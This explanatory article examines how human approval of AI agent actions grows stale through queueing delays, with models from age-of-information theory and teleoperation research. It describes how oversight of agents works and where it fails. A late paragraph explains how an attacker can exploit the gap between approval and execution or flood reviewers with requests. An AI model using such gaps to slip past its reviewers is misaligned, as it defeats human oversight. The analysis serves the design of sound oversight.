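# Delay and outdated information in human supervision of fast AI agents

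## How a human approval loop works and where its information grows old

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. Its tools let it run commands on a computer, edit files, query databases or fill in web forms, and some of those actions are hard to undo. Many agent products therefore make the agent get approval from a person, the reviewer, before it acts. The reviewer reads a description of the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

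The reviewer seldom looks at the agent's surroundings directly, and instead sees an on-screen snapshot of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. Colleagues, customers and other programs keep changing things before the agent carries out the approved action. An action that was appropriate given the snapshot can therefore be wrong by the time the agent takes it.

A decision is based on the state of the system at one moment, called check time, and the resulting action takes effect at another, called use time. An approval is stale when something that matters to the decision has changed since check time. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) require an approval to be correct at check time and still valid at use time. They studied language models that approve the actions of simulated systems, such as sensor networks and job schedulers, but they note that any approver whose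 answer arrives late faces the same hazard.

### The steps of an approval and how long each takes

The loop begins when the agent proposes an action, such as a command, and the software around the model determines whether a person has to see it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has rules that sort commands into those the agent may run without asking, those that need a person's consent and those it may never run, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. Only a command that needs consent starts an approval request.

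The agent takes seconds to write the command. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed about 4,300 real sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Codex or Claude Code, and found that the model needed a median of 5.7 seconds each time it generated output. The software then takes the snapshot and sends it to the reviewer within milliseconds on an ordinary connection.

The request then waits, perhaps because the reviewer has not noticed it or is out at lunch. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues timed, the median gap before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. These gaps include time the user spent thinking up a new task, so they are only a rough guide to how long an approval request would wait. Approvals may be much faster when the developer is at the keyboard. In the same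 data, 99% of Codex tool calls took at most about 10 seconds longer than the tool itself ran, and that extra time includes any wait for permission. Most of those calls probably needed no permission, so this is weak evidence about the ones that did.

When one reviewer supervises several agents, their questions can form a queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two Codex agents that have both stopped for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the person takes second must also wait for the first to be answered. For most people such queues are still short or absent. In a study of Codex use, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), about two thirds of individual and organizational users never ran agents side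 by side during the period studied. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

A person takes seconds to read and decide on a simple request and minutes on a long one. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that in trials of CowPilot, a tool that lets a person and an agent browse the web together, the human part of a task averaged 14 to 24 seconds. The person's answer reaches the agent in milliseconds, and the agent runs the action. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, tool calls took a median of 0.3 seconds, though about 4% took more than a minute.

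Most of an approval's age, then, usually comes from waiting for a person. Faster models and faster networks do little about that.

### Forty unused tables

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's database. It finds 40 tables that no program has used lately and, at 10:00, asks for permission to delete them. The reviewer is in a meeting. At 10:12, a colleague's new billing report starts storing its results in one of those tables. When the reviewer opens the request at 10:18, the screen still lists that table as unused. The reviewer goes through the list with some care and approves the request at 10:20. At 10:21, the agent deletes all 40 tables, including the one that now holds nine minutes of billing data.

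| Step | Usual delay | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes an action | Seconds | Just before 10:00 |
| The software takes a snapshot | Milliseconds | 10:00 |
| The request travels to the reviewer | Milliseconds | 10:00 |
| The request waits | Minutes, sometimes hours | 10:00 to 10:18 |
| The reviewer reads and decides | Seconds to minutes | 10:18 to 10:20 |
| The answer travels back | Milliseconds | 10:20 |
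| The action runs | Under a second to minutes | 10:21 |

The list was accurate at 10:00 (the check time), and the reviewer judged it correctly. But the deletion happened at 10:21 (the use time), so it relied on information that was 21 minutes old.

Shraga and colleagues count an approval's age from the moment of observation, and the example supports this. A rule that cancelled approvals five minutes after the reviewer gave them would have allowed this deletion, because the reviewer had approved it only one minute earlier. But the billing report had already been using the table for eight minutes by the time of the approval, so the approval was out of date when it was given. The time printed on a request can also mislead. If the agent had looked up the unused tables at 9:40 and spent 20 minutes on something else before asking, the request would still show 10:00, and the deletion would be based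 on information 41 minutes old.

A list refreshed at 10:18, when the reviewer opened the request, would have shown the change, but it would not have helped with a table that came into use half a minute after the approval. To catch that, software has to check again at the moment of deletion.

### The world changes, and so does the agent

The billing report is an example of the first kind of staleness, in which the world changes while the agent waits. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. Shraga and colleagues excluded deliberate interference from their study, and the normal operation of their simulated systems still invalidated approvals that had been correct. How often this happens depends on how long the agent waits and how fast its surroundings change.

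The second kind arises when the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer. In Wang, Liu and Wang's mathematical model, an agent with an open question may continue with the parts of its task that do not depend on the answer. It may also keep searching existing records for the answer, and it withdraws the question if it succeeds. This saves time, but by the time a person answers, the agent's plan may differ from the one in the request. Suppose the database agent reads on after 10:00 and at 10:08 finds in a note that three of the 40 tables feed the year-end accounts. Nothing in the database has changed, but the agent now has a reason to keep three tables that its request proposes to delete. Unless it withdraws or amends the request, the reviewer will approve a plan that the agent should have dropped. The model leaves out this problem because every human answer in it is correct by assumption.

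Runtime approval, in which a person allows or refuses single operations while the agent is at work, normally pauses the agent. Of the five kinds of security mechanism in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), it is the only one that normally does so. The pause keeps the agent's plan consistent with its request, because a paused agent has the same plan and knowledge at 10:20 as it had at 10:00.

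However, the pause stops only the agent that asked for approval. The colleague, the billing report and any other agent with access to the database carry on, and the table still comes into use at 10:12. Pausing can even make things slightly worse, because an agent that kept working might have noticed the change. When the paused agent resumes, all its information about the database is 20 minutes old, including information relevant to later actions it will take without asking anyone.

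### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

Approval before each action is one of three common ways to supervise an agent. A person can also watch the agent work, with the power to stop it, or review its actions afterwards.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies these arrangements by the person's place in the causal chain. As Faas, Dargasz and colleagues summarize it in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a reviewer is "in the loop" when the process can produce nothing without their approval. Someone who watches or reviews is "on the loop" when the process runs by itself and they can prevent, change or override its output. Baum and Laux count only the second role as oversight proper, since routine approval provides no oversight. That seems unfair to a reviewer who does read the requests.

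When an agent needs approval before each action, a slow response delays it, and its information ages while it waits. When a person merely watches, the agent continues unless the person steps in. The watcher also sees events slightly after they happen, and a stop takes effect later still. If a step takes about six seconds, roughly the sum of Zhu and colleagues' median times for the model and a tool, an agent completes 15 steps while its watcher looks away for 90 seconds. Watching closely enough to avoid this is tiring and slow. CowPilot users had to monitor the agent continuously and inspect each step, which lengthened the whole task.

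Review after an action can't prevent it, so its value depends on what people can still correct. Coding agents' work is often reviewed at a useful point in between, where the agent has finished and submitted a change, but the change joins the shared code only if a maintainer accepts it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that accepted fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to close and rejected ones 24.3 hours, with 26% of rejections taking more than a week. Some of those long waits ended without a human decision, because the coding agent Devin closed its own proposals after seven days of inactivity. The shared code can change a good deal in a week, so a submitted fix can be out of date by the time a maintainer reviews it.

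A payment or a sent message has no such halfway position. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after the payment records consent too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they audited, only 6 were clear about where the checkpoints are, while 37 were clear about the logs the system keeps.

Late review is also a problem because mistakes tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was about two thirds of the run's length. A supervisor who waits for something to look wrong will usually step in after most of the work is done.

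### How people supervise agents in practice

Wang, Li and Tian reviewed public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports for widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents, and found runtime approval in 15 of 21 production systems (71%) as of April 2026. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the material, then one classified the rest while the other spot-checked it. The count doesn't measure how many actions go through approval. Some products require approval for every command, while others require it only when an action would leave a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely.

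Users can often turn off approval requests, too. Claude Code asks before each command or edit by default, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to watching. The data is consistent with that interpretation, but interruption rates don't show how closely users watched the other turns. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

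Another way to shorten the wait is to replace the human reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model judges the riskier actions instead. To protect this model from manipulation, the designers let it see the user's messages and the agent's commands but hide the results that the tools return. This removes the wait for a human, but the model can't see the current state of the database, so it could not tell a table that came into use at 10:12 from the other 39.

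The usual figure for how far agents go on their own comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people building agents, conducted between July and October 2025. Of the 60 deployed systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. (The abstract has "at most 10" and the body of the paper "fewer than 10".) Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed rates. They also found that 66% of deployed systems could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. When nobody needs a quick result, people are under little pressure to answer a waiting request quickly.

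More recent measurements suggest that unsupervised stretches are still typically short, but that some are long. In the coding sessions of Zhu and colleagues, which run to June 2026, a user's request led to a median of 2 tool calls. One request in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred to at least 113. A person may have approved some of those calls individually, so the numbers are upper limits on how far the agents went unsupervised. The five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) were more clearly unsupervised. Agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours per run on the first draft of a research paper without asking for permission, and people only opened the terminal and supplied the access key.

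## How waiting time turns into wrong approvals

A simple formula estimates how likely an approval is to go stale. Suppose that relevant changes come at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of c. Cut the age of the approval, T, into n very short slices. A change falls in any one slice with a probability of about cT/n, so the chance that all n slices pass without a change is (1 − cT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−cT) as the slices get shorter. An approval of age T is therefore stale with probability

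1 − e^(−cT)

With one change per 10 minutes and a 4-minute delay, cT is 0.4 and the probability is 33%. The probability passes 50% at a delay of about 7 minutes and reaches 88% at 21 minutes, the delay in the database example. For a delay of 1.4 minutes, the median gap before a user's next message in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, it would be 13%.

The rate c depends on how much a request covers. If each of the 40 unused tables comes into use about once every 400 minutes on average, a request to delete one table has a 1% chance of going stale in 4 minutes. A request to delete all 40 goes stale when any of them comes into use, so its c is 40 times as high and its risk over the same 4 minutes is 33%. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes, show a similar pattern. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of simulated merges, 27.67% of coding agents' pull requests conflicted with the code they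 were meant to join, and larger ones conflicted more often.

### When requests queue for one reviewer

In practice *T* varies, partly because requests wait behind one another. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per hour, and a single reviewer takes them in order, handling an average of *m* per hour when working without a break. Review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). This is an M/M/1 queue.

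As long as a is less than m, a new request has n others ahead of it with probability (1 − a/m)(a/m)^n. It is answered after n + 1 reviews, including its own. Averaged over all values of n, the chance that a request is still unanswered after time t is e^(−(m − a)t), and the average total time is 1/(m − a).

The answer and the next relevant change are now in a race. Answers come at rate m − a and changes at rate c, so the chance that a change comes first is its share of the two rates combined:

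c/(c + m − a)

Averaging 1 − e^(−cT) over all possible waiting times gives the same expression. The table shows its values for a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour, with 6 relevant changes an hour. The last column assumes that the reviewer approves everything.

| Requests an hour | Average time to an answer | Chance that an approval is stale | Valid approvals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 minutes | 29% | 3.6 |
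| 15 | 12 minutes | 55% | 6.8 |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 86% | 2.7 |

The first row has the same 4-minute average delay as the earlier example but a slightly lower risk, because many waits are much shorter than the average.

The risk rises steeply near full load because it depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, m − a. Going from 5 to 6 requests an hour uses up one fifteenth of that capacity and adds about 1 percentage point to the risk. Going from 18 to 19 uses up half of what is left and adds 11 points. A reviewer who answers 19 requests an hour produces fewer valid approvals than one who answers 5. With these numbers, valid approvals peak at 13 or 14 requests an hour, about two thirds of capacity.

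Real review times probably vary more than the M/M/1 model allows. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI output with a standard formula that works for any spread of review times. The average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ) and by (1 + v)/2, where ρ is a/m and v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. In the M/M/1 queue v is 1, so at 15 requests an hour the wait is 9 minutes, followed by 3 minutes of review. If 93% of reviews take one minute and the rest take 30, the average is still about 3 minutes, but v is about 6 and the wait grows to more than half an hour. Bursts of requests also lengthen the wait, as when a power cut in San Francisco left driverless cars queueing for remote advice, and agents that repeat unanswered requests can make a burst worse.

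A busy reviewer may also check fewer items and spend less time on each. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is the best policy when the queue is long, because time spent on one item delays all the others. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed something similar at a software company that was trying to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and automated review spread from about 19% to 84%.

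Code changes that still got a written comment took longer. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first saved code to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending work around its human reviewers, which is equivalent to raising m in the formula. This makes approvals fresher but gives people less chance to catch a mistake. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though that is a coarse measure of quality.

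*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue and, when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, slowing agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. The last three measures widen the gap between m and a. In the example, cutting the load from 19 to 15 requests an hour reduces the stale share from 86% to 55%. Splitting the 19 requests evenly between two such reviewers, each with a separate queue, reduces it to 36%.

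### Age of information

Someone who watches an agent through progress reports can fall behind in the same way. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analysed this problem for communication networks in 2012, using a measure called the age of information. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines it as t − u, where t is the present time and u is the time at which the source produced the newest update the viewer has received. The age rises by one minute every minute until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update took to arrive.

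For the M/M/1 queue, with a now standing for reports an hour and m for the number the viewer can read, the average age is

1/a + 1/m + (a/m)²/(m − a)

*The Age of Information* (2016), which extends the analysis to several sources sharing a queue, gives this formula in an equivalent form. The first term reflects the gaps between reports and shrinks as reports become more frequent. The second is the time it takes to read a report. The third reflects the queue and grows without limit as *a* approaches *m*. The average age is lowest when *a* is about 53% of *m*.

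If a viewer needs an average of 3 minutes to read a report and receives 5 reports an hour, the viewer's latest information is about 15 minutes old on average. At 10 to 11 reports an hour, the average age falls to about 10 minutes, but at 19 an hour it rises to 60 minutes because the viewer is still reading old reports after newer ones have arrived. An agent that took roughly six seconds per step and reported every step would send 600 reports an hour, and the backlog would grow for as long as the agent ran.

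One remedy is to let each new report replace any older one still waiting, and the survey by Yates and colleagues covers queues of this kind. This works for status reports, since a complete new report makes the old one useless, but not for approval requests, because each concerns a different action and needs its own answer.

Making decisions more often doesn't help either. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) calculated that, in a queue that handles updates in order, the average age of the information used in a decision depends on how fast updates arrive and how fast the system processes them, not on how often decisions are made.

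### When old information is also wrong

The age of information doesn't show whether the viewer's picture is wrong. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) objects that age keeps growing even while the viewer knows the true state. It proposes a measure that, in its simplest form, is zero while the picture is right and otherwise counts the time since it was last right. In the database example, the list was 20 minutes old at the time of the approval but had been wrong for only 8 minutes.

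This measure suits errors that do more harm the longer they last. Maatouk and colleagues give the example of a machine that overheats while its monitor shows a normal temperature. For a single deletion, whether the list is wrong when the deletion runs matters more than how long it has been wrong. The staleness formula estimates the chance that the list is wrong at that moment.

Outdated information can also become correct again without an update if the source returns to the state the viewer has on record, as Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026) note in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources*. If the colleague had moved the billing report and its data out of the table at 10:19, the list from 10:00 would have been accurate again. The formula 1 − e^(−cT) does not account for such reversals, so it overstates the risk where they are common. For a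 condition that flips between two states at rate c, the chance that it differs from the snapshot is (1 − e^(−2cT))/2, which never exceeds 50%. In the 4-minute example, this gives 28% instead of 33%.

A reviewer can't calculate the age of incorrect information, because that would require knowing the true state. Zanni and colleagues study a monitor that likewise can't see the source and must decide when to request an update. They prove that, in their model, the monitor needs only the last state it observed and the time since then to make this decision. If the connection is reliable, the best policy can be a list of waiting times, one for each last-seen state. By the same logic, software should probably recheck a database table that was busy until yesterday sooner than one that no program has used for three years.

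Version age is easier to use. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) explains that it measures age in updates at the source, so it doesn't increase while nothing changes. An approval screen could show it as the number of changes since the snapshot. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) proposes a measure of how far behind a wrong picture is. It distinguishes a picture of the state five minutes ago from one of yesterday's state, even if the viewer has been wrong for equally long in both cases.

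### How well the assumptions hold

The rate c should count only changes that would alter the decision, and these may be a small part of all activity. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, simulated a company's records of software licences and had an agent answer 180 questions, largely from stored copies. After 28 days, outdated data caused 4 wrong answers when the system refreshed the copies on a schedule and 45 when it did not. Of those 45, 25 came from user accounts and licence assignments, which changed quickly. None came from contract terms, although the copies were 29 days old, because contracts seldom changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the exposure depends on the permitted age multiplied by the rate of change, which is cT in the formula. They tested one model on synthetic data, so the counts may not carry over to a real company.

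Software can apply the same distinction to single files. Concord, a system that Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) present in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, records which lines an agent has read and treats that reading as stale only if a later edit overlaps them. Agents often miss the changes that do matter. Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks in which a relevant sentence changed just after the agent had read it. Without help, three models answered correctly in 37.5% to 60% of cases, and a warning that the file had changed raised this to between 57.5% and 77.5%. If an agent bases a request on a stale reading, the request is already out of date when the reviewer receives it.

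Changes also tend to cluster, for instance in working hours. Suppose they still average 6 an hour, but all fall within one tenth of the time, at 60 an hour. A 4-minute delay that starts at a random moment then carries a risk of about 10%, instead of 33%. If the agent makes its requests during the busy periods, the risk is 98%. The second case seems more likely in an office, where the same people give agents work and edit the files, so an average rate taken over a whole week could badly understate the risk.

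Shraga and colleagues checked the shape of the curve by testing whether the correct verdict on actions proposed in five simulated systems would be different some steps later. After eight steps, it was different for 5.3% of the actions in a job scheduler and 48.4% in a sensor network, though the length of a step varies between systems. In two of the five systems, the figure was already near 48% after one step and then barely changed. A condition that flips back and forth very quickly would produce such a curve, but Shraga and colleagues caution that the curves alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

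In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. The basic formula, fitted to the first figure, predicts 76% after eight steps, and the version with reversals predicts 48%. Calibrating the formula on short delays can therefore greatly overstate the risk of long ones. Perhaps some actions were close to the limit of what was acceptable and others were far from it, so a few verdicts changed early and most never did.

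The formula also treats c as independent of the agents, but agents cause many of the changes. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one for the same project. They replayed the merges for 716 such pairs and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. These figures cover only conflicts in the text of the files, which version-control software detects, and not changes that merge cleanly but break the program when combined.

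More agents, or faster ones, therefore raise both a and c. Suppose the agents cause all the relevant changes, and the number of agents doubles from the level in the first row of the table. Requests then rise to 10 an hour and changes to 12, and the chance of a stale approval rises from 29% to 55%. If only the requests had doubled, the chance would have risen to 38%.

These probabilities do not apply to an attacker, who can choose when to make a change. An attacker who sees that a request has been approved can alter the file or the payment details before the agent acts. A two-second gap, almost harmless under the formula, is enough for an automated attack. The attacker can also widen the gap by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests.

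## Controlling a machine by hand through a delay

Research on how people act on outdated pictures began in the early 1960s, when engineers wanted operators (people who control or supervise a machine from a distance) to control robot arms in space from Earth. A signal to the Moon and back by relay satellite takes five to six seconds, so the operator has to wait that long to see the result of each movement.

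### Move and wait

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell published the first experiment in 1963. Their operators had to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions and close its grip. The delay was 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operators could still do the task, but they stopped guiding the hand continuously. They made a move, waited to see its result and made the next one, which became known as the move-and-wait strategy.

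In further experiments, published in 1965, Ferrell found that operators moved and waited so consistently that he could predict how long they would take, as Black recounts in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970). In simplified form, the completion time is

T ≈ T₀ + N(τ + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N is the number of waits, τ is the delay and r is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. A task that takes 4 seconds without a delay and needs ten waits would take about 16 seconds with a 1-second delay and 41 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

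Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of distance to permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore adds as many waits as doubling the distance.

Ferrell's remote hand was rudimentary, so Black repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He produced a 3.5-second delay by running videotape through two recorders, one recording the picture and the other playing it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg, in 360 trials with and without the delay. All three adopted the move-and-wait strategy without being told about it. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, and the average time again rose in a straight line with the number of waits.

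The delay affected fine positioning most. Without it, the students made up for the flat television picture by quickly moving an object back and forth around its destination until it looked right. They could not do this with the delay. Their hands also drifted while they waited. Sometimes a student pressed the arm against the table without noticing, and could waste several moves and waits before discovering why the arm no longer moved sideways.

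An experiment with three students and a few wooden objects is limited evidence for a general law, but Black's results agree with Ferrell's. The strategy also makes sense because, if the operator stops and nothing else in the scene moves, the picture is correct once the delay has passed, even though it is still 3.5 seconds old.

### Why continuous correction becomes unstable

An operator who keeps correcting without waiting can make the error grow. Suppose the operator moves an arm towards a target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance on the screen. If x is the true distance, τ is the delay and K, the gain, is how strongly the operator responds, then

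dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

When the arm reaches the target, the screen keeps showing a gap for another τ seconds. The operator keeps moving the arm and overshoots, then overshoots again on the way back.

At the limit of stability, the arm swings back and forth by a constant amount, so x = sin(ωt) should satisfy the equation. The left side is ω cos(ωt) and the right side is −K sin(ωt − ωτ). They are equal at all times if ω = K and ωτ = π/2, which means the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The limit is therefore Kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if Kτ is below this limit and grow if it is above. If Kτ is below about 0.37, the arm doesn't overshoot.

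The table shows what happens with a delay of half a second when the arm starts at rest, 10 cm from the target.

| Gain K (per second) | Kτ | Movement of the arm | Time until it stays within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | Approaches without overshooting | 2.0 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | Overshoots by 5 cm, then makes smaller and smaller swings | 3.5 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | Overshoots by 15 cm, swings back to 21 cm on the other side, and so on | Never |

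Without a delay, a gain of 4 would bring the arm within 1 cm in 0.6 seconds. With the delay, the operator has to respond much more gently or accept oscillation. A gain of 2 moves the arm faster at first than a gain of 0.7 but takes longer overall.

A person's reaction time adds to the delay, which lowers the limit, but unlike a fixed gain, a person can also anticipate or switch to moving and waiting. The general pattern still holds for people. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* analyses delay as a limit on how quickly a person can make corrections, and a tracking experiment with a human operator supported the analysis. In surgery, a review of earlier experiments summarized in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* found that small delays leave the time needed to reach a target about the same, while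 longer ones make the instrument oscillate around it.

Another surgical experiment, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested how delay affects people who cannot slow down. With delays above 1.5 seconds, participants tracing a path began alternating between moving and pausing. This preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the researchers imposed a pace and a 90-second limit, accuracy worsened as the delay grew, and some participants didn't finish.

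### Remote driving

A remote driver in traffic can't stop after every turn of the wheel. In a simulator study published in 2019, Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive around pylons, follow a winding road and park. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) lists the delays as 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds (ms) in each direction. Drivers therefore saw the effect of turning the wheel up to 667 ms later, including 67 ms for the equipment.

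Median speed around the pylons fell from 20 km/h without added delay to 18 km/h with a 300 ms round trip and 15 km/h with 600 ms. On the winding road, only the longer delay slowed people significantly. Delay had no significant effect on parking, which people did at about 4 km/h. Neumeier concludes that a round trip below 300 ms is good enough for trained operators. That seems reasonable for easy roads, but 300 ms had already slowed people significantly around the pylons, and drivers found the work more demanding even where their driving did not get worse.

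Newer studies broadly agree, though they are small. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot along a route with delays of up to 500 ms between the joystick and the robot. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 ms. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests they were working harder before their performance dropped.

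Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested 25 people in a driving simulator with either 100 or 300 ms of added delay. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often, as expected from the stability argument. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were rare and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the effect on crashes remains uncertain. The simulator had a built-in delay of 413 ms, so the total delay exceeded Neumeier's recommended limit of 300 ms in every condition. This may explain why adding more delay changed average speed so little.

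When a person drives a real car remotely, the car itself may cause more of the delay than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that a car's steering lagged behind the operator's commands by up to 750 ms, largely because of the steering system. The researchers considered the car safe to operate remotely only below 20 km/h. At that speed, it travels about 4 metres in 750 ms.

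### Remote surgery

Surgeons need more precision, but published delay limits for remote surgery range from 100 ms to more than half a second. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes tests of the ZEUS surgical robot with delays of up to a second. The delay had a pronounced effect only above a 400 ms round trip, and the testers put the tolerable maximum at about 600 ms.

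In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues point out that earlier laboratory tests used stationary targets, while a patient's organs move with breathing and heartbeat. They mounted their tasks on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute, with an amplitude of 1 cm, and tested 34 people at delays of up to 300 ms. At its fastest, the platform moved nearly 4 mm in 300 ms.

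The hardest task, moving rings from one hand to the other and onto rods, took 40.7 seconds without a delay, 51.2 seconds with a 100 ms delay and 58.7 seconds with a 150 ms delay. Nankaku and colleagues still judged delays of up to 100 ms acceptable, because surgeons experienced with robots performed about as well with such delays as less experienced people did without one. However, only five participants were experienced with robots, and it is debatable whether matching a less experienced surgeon is good enough for an operation.

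Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) review such findings in a letter, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*. They describe delays below 200 ms as ideal and 200 to 320 ms as possibly manageable, but warn that claims about remote surgery go beyond the evidence, partly because real networks vary. On a good connection, the delay can be far below these limits. It was about 12 ms in five operations reported in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*. A disconnected cable caused the only interruption to the surgeon's commands, and a surgeon at the bedside took over.

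### Why the thresholds differ

| Task | Reported threshold | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical tasks on a moving target (Nankaku and colleagues) | 100 ms | Experienced surgeons still match less experienced people working without a delay |
| Steering a simulated robot (Chen and colleagues) | 200 to 300 ms | First significant fall in speed and accuracy |
| Simulated driving (Neumeier) | 300 ms | Driving performance and workload |
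| Tests of the ZEUS robot (*Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*) | About 600 ms | Highest tolerable delay |
| Tracing a path (*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*) | 1.5 to 2 seconds | People start to move and pause |

The threshold varies partly because the tasks differ. It is lower when the scene is moving, because the operator can no longer get a correct picture by waiting. It is also lower when the task needs fast or precise correction, which is why a 600 ms delay slowed driving around pylons but had no clear effect on parking. The threshold is higher when operators are free to slow down, provided the study counts mistakes rather than time.

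The rest comes from how researchers define and measure a threshold. The shortest delay at which they find a significant difference depends on how many people took part and how far apart the tested delays were. Nankaku and colleagues found no significant difference between 70 and 100 ms, but those delays are only 30 ms apart, and performance at 70 ms was already worse than with no delay.

Studies also differ in which delays they count. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarize the 2019 driving study as finding little harm at 150 ms and clear harm at 300 ms. Those are one-way delays, and the drivers experienced twice as much. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own figures of 100 and 300 ms exclude the simulator's existing 413 ms, although they also report the total. An engineer who copies a threshold from one system to another without checking what it includes could easily be wrong by a factor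 of two.

### Predictive displays and the Smith predictor

Engineers can show the operator an estimate of the current situation instead of shortening the delay. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) mentions an earlier approach to remote driving that displays the vehicle's predicted position on the screen. The computer takes the steering and braking commands sent since the car recorded the latest picture, uses a model of the car to calculate where they have moved it, and draws the car there.

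In 1957, Otto Smith invented a related method for automatic controllers, now called the Smith predictor, which also corrects for errors in the model. It works as follows:

1. The controller sends each command both to the machine and to a computer model of the machine.
2. The model responds without the delay and gives an estimate of the machine's current position.
3. The computer holds a copy of this estimate for the length of the delay, then compares it with the measurement that arrives from the machine at that moment.
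4. It adds any difference to the newest estimate, and the controller acts on the result.

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the difference is always zero. The controller then responds to the machine's current position, so the delay no longer limits the gain. In the earlier example, a gain of 4 would bring the arm within 1 cm in 0.6 seconds instead of making it swing more and more widely. If the half-second delay were all in the returning picture, the operator would see the real arm arrive at 1.1 seconds.

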